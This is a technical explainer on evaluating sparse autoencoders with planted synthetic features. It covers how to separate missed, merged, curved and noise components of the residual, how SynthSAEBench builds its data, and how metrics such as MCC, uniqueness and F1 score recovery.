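# Testing sparse dictionaries on planted features: telling missed features from noise

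## What a sparse dictionary leaves unexplained, and why features are planted

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers at each layer, called an activation vector, and computes its output from these vectors. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for rewriting activation vectors in more readable terms. An algorithm uses many examples to find a large set of fixed vectors, called the dictionary, so that a weighted sum of just a few of them approximates any given activation vector. Researchers hope that each dictionary vector stands for one feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the mention of a city.

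The sum never matches the activation exactly. The difference, called the residual, might contain features for which the dictionary has no vector. It might also be noise, the result of a dictionary vector that mixes up two features, or structure that a few fixed vectors cannot capture. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check against, so researchers also make artificial activations from features they choose, train a dictionary on those activations, and examine the residual. These chosen features are called planted features, and the experimenter knows each one's direction and when it fires.

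### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for dictionary learning on language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and computes

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, the $b$ terms are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

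$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary vector. A latent is a hidden unit together with its dictionary vector. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector plus the sum of the active latents' dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation. SAEs usually have many more latents than the model's activation vector has entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

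The SAE is trained to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small while using few active latents. Older SAEs limit the number of active latents by penalising the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), which also shrinks every activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues instead used a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the rest. Another common variant, JumpReLU, zeroes any activation below a learned threshold. L0 denotes the average number of latents active on one input, which for a TopK SAE equals $k$.

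The standard score for the reconstruction is explained variance,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that returned the mean activation every time would score 0. One minus this number is the fraction of variance unexplained. It measures the size of the residual and nothing else about it.

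All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each concept has a direction in activation space and an activation is the sum of the directions of the few concepts present. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more features than that must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of planted features, puts 16,384 feature directions into 768 dimensions. The absolute cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same line. Projecting an activation onto a feature's direction therefore also picks up, on average, about 15% of the closest neighbour's strength whenever that neighbour is active. This interference is called superposition noise, but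 it has structure because it depends entirely on which features are active.

Researchers disagree about how much real networks use superposition. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for it in an early image model. Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. If Cammarata is right, there may be less need for SAEs. It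 would still be fair to test them on superposition, since researchers designed them to undo it.

### Three terms in the residual

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, wrote down a general model of an activation that does not assume the linear representation hypothesis in full. It assumes only that some features are linear:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

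Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength on this input, which is usually zero. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ covers the rest. Engels and colleagues say it could be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features, or anything else that does not lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

Now take an SAE with $m$ latents, fewer than the $n$ features. Suppose, as Engels and colleagues do, that it learns the $m$ most common features and learns them imperfectly, with directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Subtracting its reconstruction from the input gives

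$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i y_i}_{\text{missed}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced}} + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

(Engels and colleagues print the introduced term with the opposite sign; the order here is the one that follows from the subtraction.)

The missed term is the sum of the features that have no latent. The introduced term is error that the SAE itself adds. For example, if a latent has the right direction but fires at 4.5 when the feature's true strength is 5, it leaves an error of 0.5 along that direction. An L1 penalty will produce such errors across the whole dictionary. The dense remainder would be present no matter how well the SAE learned its $m$ features.

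The terms add up exactly, but they are not independent. Because directions overlap, a feature missing from the dictionary can raise the activation of a latent that points in a similar direction. The missing feature then contributes to the residual twice, once directly and once by changing that latent's activation.

### Missed, merged, curved, noise

The formula's terms only partly match the distinctions a researcher wants to make. For example, one term combines noise, which is worthless, with nonlinear features, which might matter a great deal. It is more useful to separate four cases.

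A missed feature is one that no latent represents. SynthSAEBench makes such features unavoidable. It has 16,384 planted features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it because, they argue, SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same set-up and assumes that the SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features, leaving the other 12,288 unrepresented. Each time a missed feature fires, it leaves a vector along the same direction in the residual, so it could in principle be learned.

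A merged feature is a latent whose direction mixes two or more true features. Suppose "dog" and "barking" have perpendicular directions and usually fire together, and the SAE has given them a single latent pointing halfway between. When both fire at equal strength, the reconstruction is perfect. When "dog" fires alone at strength 1, the latent's best reconstruction contains half of "dog" and an equal amount of "barking", which is not in the input. Half the squared length of the input ends up in the residual. This case falls under two terms of the three-term formula, because the latent's skewed direction counts as introduced error and the feature without its own latent counts as missed. Merging is a realistic worry. Earlier work found that SAEs struggle with correlated and hierarchical features, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build both into their data.

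A curved feature, or feature manifold, has values that lie along a curve or a surface instead of a single direction. For example, the twelve months of the year could sit around a circle, with December next to January. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. An SAE can only approximate a circle by spacing latents around it. With four latents, one firing at a time, a point midway between two neighbours leaves half of its squared length in the residual. With twelve latents, the worst case falls to about 7%. If two neighbouring latents may fire together, the gap closes, but L0 goes up, and the dictionary still has no entry for "month", only a collection of separate arcs. Other shapes are harder to approximate, such as the "onion-like" features that Engels and colleagues also mention. Another group found these in small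 recurrent networks trained on synthetic data, and they do not lie in any linear subspace of their own.

Noise is variation that doesn't come from any feature. If an experimenter adds an independent random number to every entry of every activation, no fixed vector will help predict the next number, and even the best possible dictionary will leave most of the noise unexplained.

### What depends on the answer

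The unexplained remainder is large enough to matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions worsened to the level expected of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

If missed features cause most of such a loss, the remedy is a larger dictionary, and the only obstacle is the compute it takes. Merged features require a different training method, because the current one does little to separate two features that nearly always appear together, even when the SAE has latents to spare. If the remainder is curved structure, extra latents only approximate it with a finer polygon, and it makes more sense to use a dictionary whose entries are planes or surfaces. If the remainder is noise, an explained variance of 0.9 is as good as 1.

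Noise is harmless to leave out only if the network doesn't use it. Engels and colleagues split the residuals of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 model into a part that a linear function of the input predicts and the remainder. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. So neither part, taken as a whole, seems to be variation that the network ignores. They concluded that there is room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger".

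The question also matters for how people use SAEs now. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers take a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look at which latents were active. A dictionary that misses some features can still be useful for that, but the absence of any latent for, say, deception means little if the residual is full of missed features. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

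### Why a real network does not settle it

Training a bigger SAE generally shrinks the residual, but this is weak evidence that the residual contained missed features. The extra latents can pick up missed features, but they can also pull merged ones apart or cut circles into smaller arcs, and all of these raise explained variance. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE limited to one latent at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having a latent near every point in the space, without finding any features. A residual that stops shrinking isn't decisive evidence of noise either. Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fit better with a floor that no increase in size removes, and they suggested unstructured noise as one possible cause, along with other kinds of structure in the activations.

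Inspecting the latents by eye does not help much either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised, untrained networks. If latents can look meaningful in such networks, meaningful-looking latents are weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, and even weaker evidence about the features it has missed.

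With planted features, the experimenter knows every $w_i$ and every $y_i$, and can calculate the missed and introduced terms of the residual directly. The experimenter can also introduce the causes of the residual one at a time, using a dataset with too many features for the dictionary, one that contains a circle, or one with added noise. A null dataset with no features shows what the method outputs when there is nothing to find.

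The size of a residual is a poor guide to how well a dictionary matches the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on SynthSAEBench that scored four types of SAE by how closely their dictionary vectors matched the planted directions, with 1 as a perfect match. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents left 10.3% of the variance unexplained and scored 0.644. A BatchTopK SAE, which shares its active latents across a batch of inputs, left 10.9% unexplained with 100 active latents and scored 0.489. On a real network, where the true directions are unknown, the two would have looked about equally good.

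Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an even sharper mismatch. In their runs, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best despite poor explained variance. In these SAEs, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the input unaided. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using its own training settings, ranks Matryoshka SAEs last for recovery, so the ranking of architectures is not yet very reliable. But recovery can at least be measured, because the planted features are known.

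The weakness of planted data is that they contain only what somebody thought to put in. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. If an SAE fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, it is unlikely to work on a language model, where the hypothesis may be false. Even an SAE that succeeds on the benchmark may still fail on a language model, though its success is stronger evidence that it will work there the more closely the planted features resemble real ones.

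## Building a dataset with known features

Most planted datasets follow one recipe. The experimenter picks $n$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. To make an input, a program switches on a few features at random, gives each active feature a strength, and adds up the results:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i + b$$

As before, $y_i$ is a feature's direction and $w_i$ is its strength; $b$ is a constant vector. Every choice in this recipe affects how hard the features are to recover, and it is easy to build a dataset on which almost any method succeeds.

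### Planted dictionaries before SAEs

The recipe comes from signal processing. Its simplest form is the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) defines as the product of two independent random tables. One table uses zeros and ones to mark which features are on. The other contains their strengths, drawn from a standard normal distribution. All features fire equally often and independently of one another, and half of the strengths are negative.

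Gribonval and Schnass (2009) used this model in *Dictionary Identification* to study when L1 minimisation can identify a planted dictionary. They proved that, with high probability, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 criterion if its directions do not overlap much and the number of samples is at least a constant times $n \log n$. The proof assumes as many features as dimensions, so it does not cover superposition. They also simulated two features in two dimensions. When the features fired rarely, with probability $p$, errors were very unlikely if the absolute cosine similarity of their directions was below about $1 - p$. So the less often features fire, the more similar their directions can be, up to a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for features that fire on a tenth of inputs.

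In 2006 the engineers who developed K-SVD, an algorithm for learning dictionaries, tested it on data with more features than dimensions. They drew 50 random directions in 20 dimensions and made 1,500 signals, each a combination of three directions, with either no added noise or one of three levels of it. Then they counted how many of the 50 directions the algorithm found to within a small tolerance.

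Sharkey and colleagues applied this kind of test to SAEs in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with an average of five features active per input and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. To their slight surprise, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all of the features if the penalty was in the right range and the dictionary had at least as many latents as features. The same diagnostics gave quite different results on a small language model.

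Readers objected in the comments that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio, and the reply accepted that features in real networks probably interfere much more strongly. Sharkey and colleagues had already listed limited superposition among the possible reasons for the mismatch.

### The standard SynthSAEBench settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their generator to be larger and less convenient than these early tests. Its standard configuration is as follows.

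| Setting | Standard value |
|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
| Directions | random, then nudged apart for 100 steps |
| Firing probabilities | Zipfian with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Mean strength when active | 5.0 for the most frequent feature, falling to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Correlation | random, rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees holding 10,880 features |
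| Added noise | none |
| Active features per input (L0) | about 34 |
| Recommended dictionary width | 4,096 latents |
| Training inputs | 200 million |

The activations have an average length of 28, to match those in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The number of features is a compromise, because adding more slows the generator. On one H100 GPU, it makes about 300,000 inputs per second with 16,000 features, but only about 7,000 per second with a million.

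### How much random directions overlap

If there are no more features than dimensions, the experimenter can make all the directions perpendicular. Measuring an activation along one direction then gives that feature's strength exactly. If there are more features than dimensions, experimenters usually draw the directions at random and accept whatever overlap results.

The cosine similarity of two random directions is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions. Most pairs are therefore almost perpendicular. But each feature in SynthSAEBench has 16,383 potential neighbours, and the closest of them will overlap with it much more than a typical one. The chance that a given neighbour's absolute cosine similarity exceeds $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. The closest of about $n$ neighbours should sit near the point where this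 chance is $1/n$:

$$e^{-dt^2/2} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

For SynthSAEBench, this gives 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso print the approximation without the 2, as $\sqrt{\ln n / d}$, which gives 0.11, but they report an overlap of about 0.15. The missing 2 seems to be a typo. They also say that the overlap among ten trillion features falls below 0.1 at 6,000 dimensions, which matches the formula with the 2. Without it, 3,000 dimensions would be enough.

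The small remaining gap, between 0.16 and 0.15, comes from the approximation. Four standard deviations out, the tail of a normal distribution is only about a fifth as large as the exponential alone. After correcting for this, the closest neighbour is on average 4.1 standard deviations from perpendicular, and 4.1 times 0.036 is 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give the exact distribution, which gives the same figure.

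Since $n$ appears only inside a logarithm, overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. A billion features in 2,000 dimensions would overlap by about 0.14, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their much smaller benchmark comparable to a language model with two billion parameters.

The formula also weakens the objection to the 2022 experiment. With 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest neighbour overlaps by about 0.20, which is more than in SynthSAEBench, even though that benchmark has 21 features per dimension. So low overlap probably didn't make recovery easy. It seems more important that the dictionary had a latent for every feature and that, as explained below, the features fired independently.

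A feature's closest neighbour is usually off, so the interference on a typical input comes mostly from many small overlaps with the features that are on. An activation of length 28, spread over 768 dimensions, has a component of about 1 along a typical direction. A feature that is off therefore often appears to have a strength of around 1 or −1, while a feature that is on adds 4 or 5. This gap is large enough to detect most firings, but the interference is too large to measure strengths precisely.

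Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which raises the closest-neighbour overlap from about 0.11 to 0.26. Most types of SAE explained less variance as the overlap grew, but the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more while recovering the planted features less well. It chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. With heavy overlap, a flexible enough encoder can fit the interference using the wrong latents, so a small residual is even weaker evidence than usual that the SAE has found the planted features.

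### Firing rates and strengths

In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model every feature is equally common, unlike concepts in text. SynthSAEBench instead makes the firing probability of the $i$-th feature follow $i^{-0.5}$, rescaled to fit between the two limits in the table. Rare features are harder to recover because they contribute so little to the squared error, not because the SAE is trained on too few examples. A feature that fires on 0.05% of inputs still fires 100,000 times in 200 million. At strength 4, however, its variance is about 0.008, while a feature that fires on 40% of inputs at strength 5 has a variance of 6. An SAE with too few latents therefore reduces its error 750 times as much by learning the common feature.

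An average input has 34 active features, about 25 of which are among the 4,096 most frequent, according to the benchmark's documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. An SAE that learned exactly those 4,096 would miss about nine active features per input, so its L0 should be about 25, not 34. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

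Counting the active features in the finished data is a useful check on the number calculated from the settings. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, modelled their dataset on that of Sharkey and colleagues but divided the features into 12 groups. By their written description, each input activates three features from a single group. However, they report 36 active features, which is what three from every group would give, and they set their SAEs to use 36 latents. If the code followed the written description, the SAEs used twelve times as many latents as there were active features.

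For the strengths, SynthSAEBench uses a rectified Gaussian:

$$w_i = \max(0,\ \mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is a fresh standard normal draw, $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean strength and $\sigma_i$ its spread, typically around 0.5. Cutting off negative values suits SAEs, whose latents cannot be negative. With the standard settings the cut-off almost never comes into play.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the spread of firing strengths from 0.5 to as much as 10, the learned directions matched the planted ones better, but the latents became worse at detecting when a feature was on. Very strong firings make a direction stand out, while weak ones are lost in the superposition noise. At a spread of 10, the cut-off also turns nearly a third of the intended firings into zeros, which no detector could find. The experimenter should therefore store the final strengths as the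 ground truth, not the on-off draws that came before them.

### Correlated firing

Merging happens mainly among features that fire together, so a useful generator has to control which ones do. Sharkey and colleagues drew correlated firing probabilities but then switched each feature on or off independently. As they confirmed to a commenter, this meant that knowing one feature was on gave no information about any other.

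SynthSAEBench uses a Gaussian copula, a method for producing yes-or-no events that have chosen probabilities and are also correlated. For each input the generator draws one number $g_i$ per feature from a joint normal distribution with correlation matrix $\Sigma$. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds a threshold:

$$g_i > \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the firing probability and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A feature that should fire on 40% of inputs has a threshold of 0.25, and one that should fire on 0.05% has a threshold of 3.29. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are positively correlated, they tend to cross their thresholds on the same inputs, but each feature keeps its own overall firing rate.

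A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. The generator avoids storing it by drawing 25 shared random numbers per input. Each feature's $g_i$ is a sum of these numbers with fixed weights, plus random noise specific to that feature, so two features with similar weights tend to fire together.

In the standard configuration this effect is weak. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between two features' numbers is typically about 0.05 in either direction. Raising the scale strengthens the correlations only a little, because the shared part of $g_i$ cannot have a variance above 1, and the generator shrinks all the weights whenever any feature would exceed this limit. Among 16,384 features a few always have unusually large weights, so the typical correlation cannot exceed about 0.08. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising the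 scale to 0.25 made most SAEs explain more variance and detect features slightly less well, a milder effect than that of superposition. Merging would change the results in the same direction, but the experiment covered only weak correlations, so it provides little evidence about features that nearly always appear together.

For those, the experimenter has to set the correlations directly. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the documentation for the underlying toolkit, has a 16-feature example with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

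### Parents and children

Hierarchy is a much stronger form of dependence. A golden retriever is always a dog, so a "golden retriever" feature should never fire without "dog". SynthSAEBench arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees, each with four children per node and three levels below the root. The remaining 5,504 features are outside the trees.

After the copula selects the active features, the generator makes three changes. It sets a child's strength to zero if its parent is off. If several children of one parent are still on, it keeps one at random and switches off the rest, since an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. Finally, it multiplies the remaining child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's mean, so that a weak "dog" comes with a weak "golden retriever".

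The first two changes make children rarer than intended, so the generator draws them more often to compensate. Suppose a root feature fires on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should fire on 2%. If the generator drew each child at 2%, independently of the parent, the child would stay active on only 0.2% of inputs. Dividing by the parent's probability raises the draw rate to 20%. When the parent is on, a child then has an average of 0.6 active siblings, so the generator multiplies the rate by a further 1.6, which makes 32%. After the random choice among siblings, each child fires on 1.97% of inputs. The correction is approximate, and it cannot work if the children's target rates add up to more than the parent's, because only one child may fire at a time.

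Hierarchical features are harder to recover because an SAE can activate fewer latents by learning the wrong features. To represent a golden retriever correctly, it must activate two latents, one for "dog" and one for "golden retriever", and both count toward a limited L0. A single latent that points along the sum of both directions can replace them, so the "dog" latent can fire only for other dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. It leaves very little in the residual, even though the "dog" latent no longer detects all dogs.

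### Noise

SynthSAEBench has no noise term. Its activations come only from planted features and a constant vector, so an experimenter who wants to study noise has to add it. The simplest way is to add an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $d$ entries, which raises the total variance by $d\sigma^2$.

Noise of this kind can take up a noticeable share of the variance while making features barely harder to detect. In SynthSAEBench, noise equal to 5% of the variance requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.23. Even a perfect dictionary would then lose almost five points of explained variance. But along any one feature's direction, the noise is only about 0.23, compared with existing superposition noise of about 1.

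Sharkey and colleagues suggested another kind of noise, in which a feature's direction varies slightly each time it fires. The resulting error appears only when the feature is on and grows with the feature's strength. It is easier to mistake for a missed feature than background noise is, because a missed child feature would also appear only when its parent is on.

### Which test sets to build

The standard SynthSAEBench configuration is a poor starting point for learning what each kind of residual looks like, because it produces missed and merged features at the same time. Its narrow dictionary guarantees missed features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that training on squared error with too few latents also encourages the SAE to mix features, which they regard as the problem that better SAEs should solve.

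Another risk of relying on a single dataset is that methods become tuned to it. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin had Anthropic's Claude work on improving SAEs on the standard benchmark. Within about two days, it raised the score for detecting planted features from 0.88 to 0.97. Chanin suspected that part of the gain came from tuning to that dataset, and results on language models were mixed. Chanin planned a suite of synthetic models with different properties.

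A reasonable minimum is seven test sets:

1. A clean set, with perpendicular directions, independent firing and one latent per feature. Decode Research's starting example has 16 features in 32 dimensions, each on for a quarter of inputs. Apart from the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, a large residual here means that something is wrong with the training.
2. A set with missed features, made by giving the SAE fewer latents than there are features. The surplus features should be rare and fire independently, so that the SAE has little reason to mix them into other latents.
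3. A set with merged features, in which some pairs nearly always fire together although the dictionary has room for all of them. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* uses a tiny version, with inputs made up of sets of composed features in just two dimensions.
4. A set with curved features, in which, for example, some features take two directions each and their values lie on a circle.
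5. A noisy set, which is the clean set plus random noise of known variance.
6. A mixture of all four problems with known shares. The experimenter can fix the variance of the noise in advance, but has to calculate the missed and merged shares after training, from the stored strengths and the learned dictionary. It helps to give each source its own perpendicular block of dimensions at first, because the variances of overlapping sources do not simply add up. A more realistic mixture could take its firing patterns from an SAE trained on a real network.
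7. A null dataset with no planted features. Pure independent noise is too easy, since a method could recognise it just by noticing that all directions have equal variance. A better choice is a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the mixture. It has the same variance in every direction but no sparse features, so any feature that a method reports there is a false positive.

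## Scoring which planted features were recovered

After training an SAE on one of these test sets, the experimenter can compare the learned directions with the planted ones, and the latents' firings with the true firings. Researchers mainly use four scores for this. Each can be perfect for a dictionary that is clearly wrong, so the experimenter needs to know which errors leave each score unchanged.

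### Comparing directions

Let $y_i$ be the direction of planted feature $i$ and $v_j$ the dictionary vector of latent $j$, both scaled to length 1, with $n$ features and $m$ latents in total. The best-match cosine similarity of a feature is

$$c_i = \max_j \left| v_j \cdot y_i \right|$$

The largest absolute cosine similarity between a planted feature and any latent equals 1 if some latent points exactly along the feature. Sharkey and colleagues averaged this score over all the features in their 2022 test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a stricter version without the absolute value, which excludes latents that point away from a feature because they cannot help to rebuild it.

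One latent can be the best match for several features, so the average can be higher when latents merge features than when they learn them individually. Suppose an SAE has one latent for every four features, and the features are all perpendicular. If each latent learns a different feature perfectly, the average is 0.25. If each latent instead points midway between a different group of four features, its cosine similarity with each of them is 0.5, so the average is 0.5, even though the SAE has not learned any feature properly.

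The usual remedy is to pair latents with features so that each is used at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs $M$ with the largest total similarity, and the mean over these pairs is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, n)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left| v_j \cdot y_i \right|$$

The name is older than this formula. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the name to a 2016 paper that compared true signals with their estimates by correlation rather than by direction.

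When the score is divided by the smaller of $m$ and $n$, an SAE with too few latents is not penalized for the features it misses. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, showed this for the correlation version of MCC by building encoders that kept some true factors and dropped the others. The score stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor was left. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which compares SAEs of different sizes with each other, uses a better denominator, the full size of the first dictionary, including entries without a partner. The numerator is the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. With the planted features as the first dictionary, the result is the share of features recovered.

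Uniqueness is a check for duplicates. For each latent, the experimenter finds the closest planted feature, then counts how many different features appear:

$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{\left|\{\, i^*(j) : j = 1, \dots, m \,\}\right|}{m}, \qquad i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \left| v_j \cdot y_i \right|$$

Uniqueness does not depend on how close the matches are. If 4,096 latents were each matched at random to one of 16,384 features, uniqueness would still be about 88%. A high uniqueness therefore means little unless the similarities are also high.

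### Comparing firings

A latent can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to it. The latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. With TP for correct firings, FP for false alarms and FN for firings of the feature that the latent missed,

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

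Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fires. F1 is high only if both are high. Accuracy would be useless here because the 4,096 most frequent features in SynthSAEBench are each on for about 0.6% of inputs on average, so a detector that never fired would be right more than 99% of the time.

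F1 does not depend on whether the latent gets the feature's strength right. It is also an average over latents, so neither a feature with no latent nor a second copy of a good latent lowers it.

### A worked example

In this example, three planted features, "dog", "barking" and "Paris", have perpendicular directions. "Dog" and "barking" each fire on 10% of inputs, and they fire together on 8% of inputs. The table shows scores for four invented dictionaries. In the last one, a single latent points midway between "dog" and "barking" and fires whenever either feature fires.

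| Dictionary | Latents | Best match, mean over features | MCC | Uniqueness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | dog, barking, Paris | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One feature missed | dog, Paris | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One latent duplicated | dog, dog, barking, Paris | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Two features merged | dog + barking, Paris | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Only the best-match average reveals the missed feature, and only uniqueness reveals the duplicate. The merged latent barely affects F1, because "dog" is on for 10 of every 12 inputs on which the latent fires. Its cosine similarity with "dog", only 0.71, is much clearer evidence of the merge. However, the best-match average is higher for the merged dictionary than for the one with a missed feature, even though the merged dictionary has one clean latent and the other has two. Counting the features with a match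 above 0.8 ranks them correctly, with one out of three for the merged dictionary and two out of three for the one with a missed feature.

Comparing activations instead of directions would hide the merge. If each feature has a constant strength when it fires, "dog" and "barking" correlate at 0.78, and their sum correlates at 0.94 with either one. Joshi and colleagues proved more generally that as the true factors become more correlated, the correlation version of MCC approaches 1 even for an encoder that mixes all of them together.

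### What a random dictionary scores

A similarity of 0.4 might look like partial success, but in a space with few dimensions a dictionary can reach it without any training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* planted 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and gave its SAEs 3,200 latents. The formula for the overlap between planted features also gives the typical best match between a planted feature and $m$ random latents:

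$$t_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 3200}{100}} \approx 0.40$$

The exact distribution gives a slightly lower figure, about 0.36. For 4,096 random latents in SynthSAEBench's 768 dimensions, the figure is only about 0.14.

A threshold for calling a feature recovered has to be well above this level, since 0.36 is only the typical best match and some of the 3,200 features will have better ones by luck. There are $nm$ pairs of a feature and a latent, about ten million here. The threshold at which one lucky pair is expected in the whole dataset is

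$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (nm)}{d}} \approx 0.57$$

or 0.50 by the exact distribution.

The threshold must be higher still to keep a latent that merges two features from counting as a match for both. The squares of a latent's cosine similarities with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so a latent cannot have a similarity above 0.71 with two perpendicular features at once. If the two features overlap with cosine similarity $c$, a latent midway between them has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each. This is 0.76 for a typical feature and its closest neighbour in SynthSAEBench, and 0.82 for the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

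*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a cut-off of 0.8, which is far above chance and high enough to exclude most merged latents on SynthSAEBench. In 100 dimensions it is a little too low, and 0.9 would be safer, because a latent midway between two close features would count as a match for both at 0.8. The choice hardly affects the paper's most striking result, that a BatchTopK SAE with respectable explained variance matched only three of the 3,200 features above 0.8.

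Part of a feature can remain in the residual even after the feature passes the threshold. If no other latent contributes to reconstructing it, a latent with cosine similarity $c$ to the feature leaves at least $1 - c^2$ of the feature's squared length unexplained. That minimum is 36% at a similarity of 0.8 and about 10% at 0.95.

For work on residuals, labeling every planted feature is more useful than reporting one average. A reasonable rule is to call a feature recovered if it has a one-to-one partner above the threshold, and missed if its best match is no better than chance. It is merged if its best latent falls between these two levels and has a similar cosine with at least one other feature. The rule fails when a latent merges many features. A latent that mixes $k$ perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, so in 100 dimensions a mixture of eight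 features already matches each of them no better than chance.

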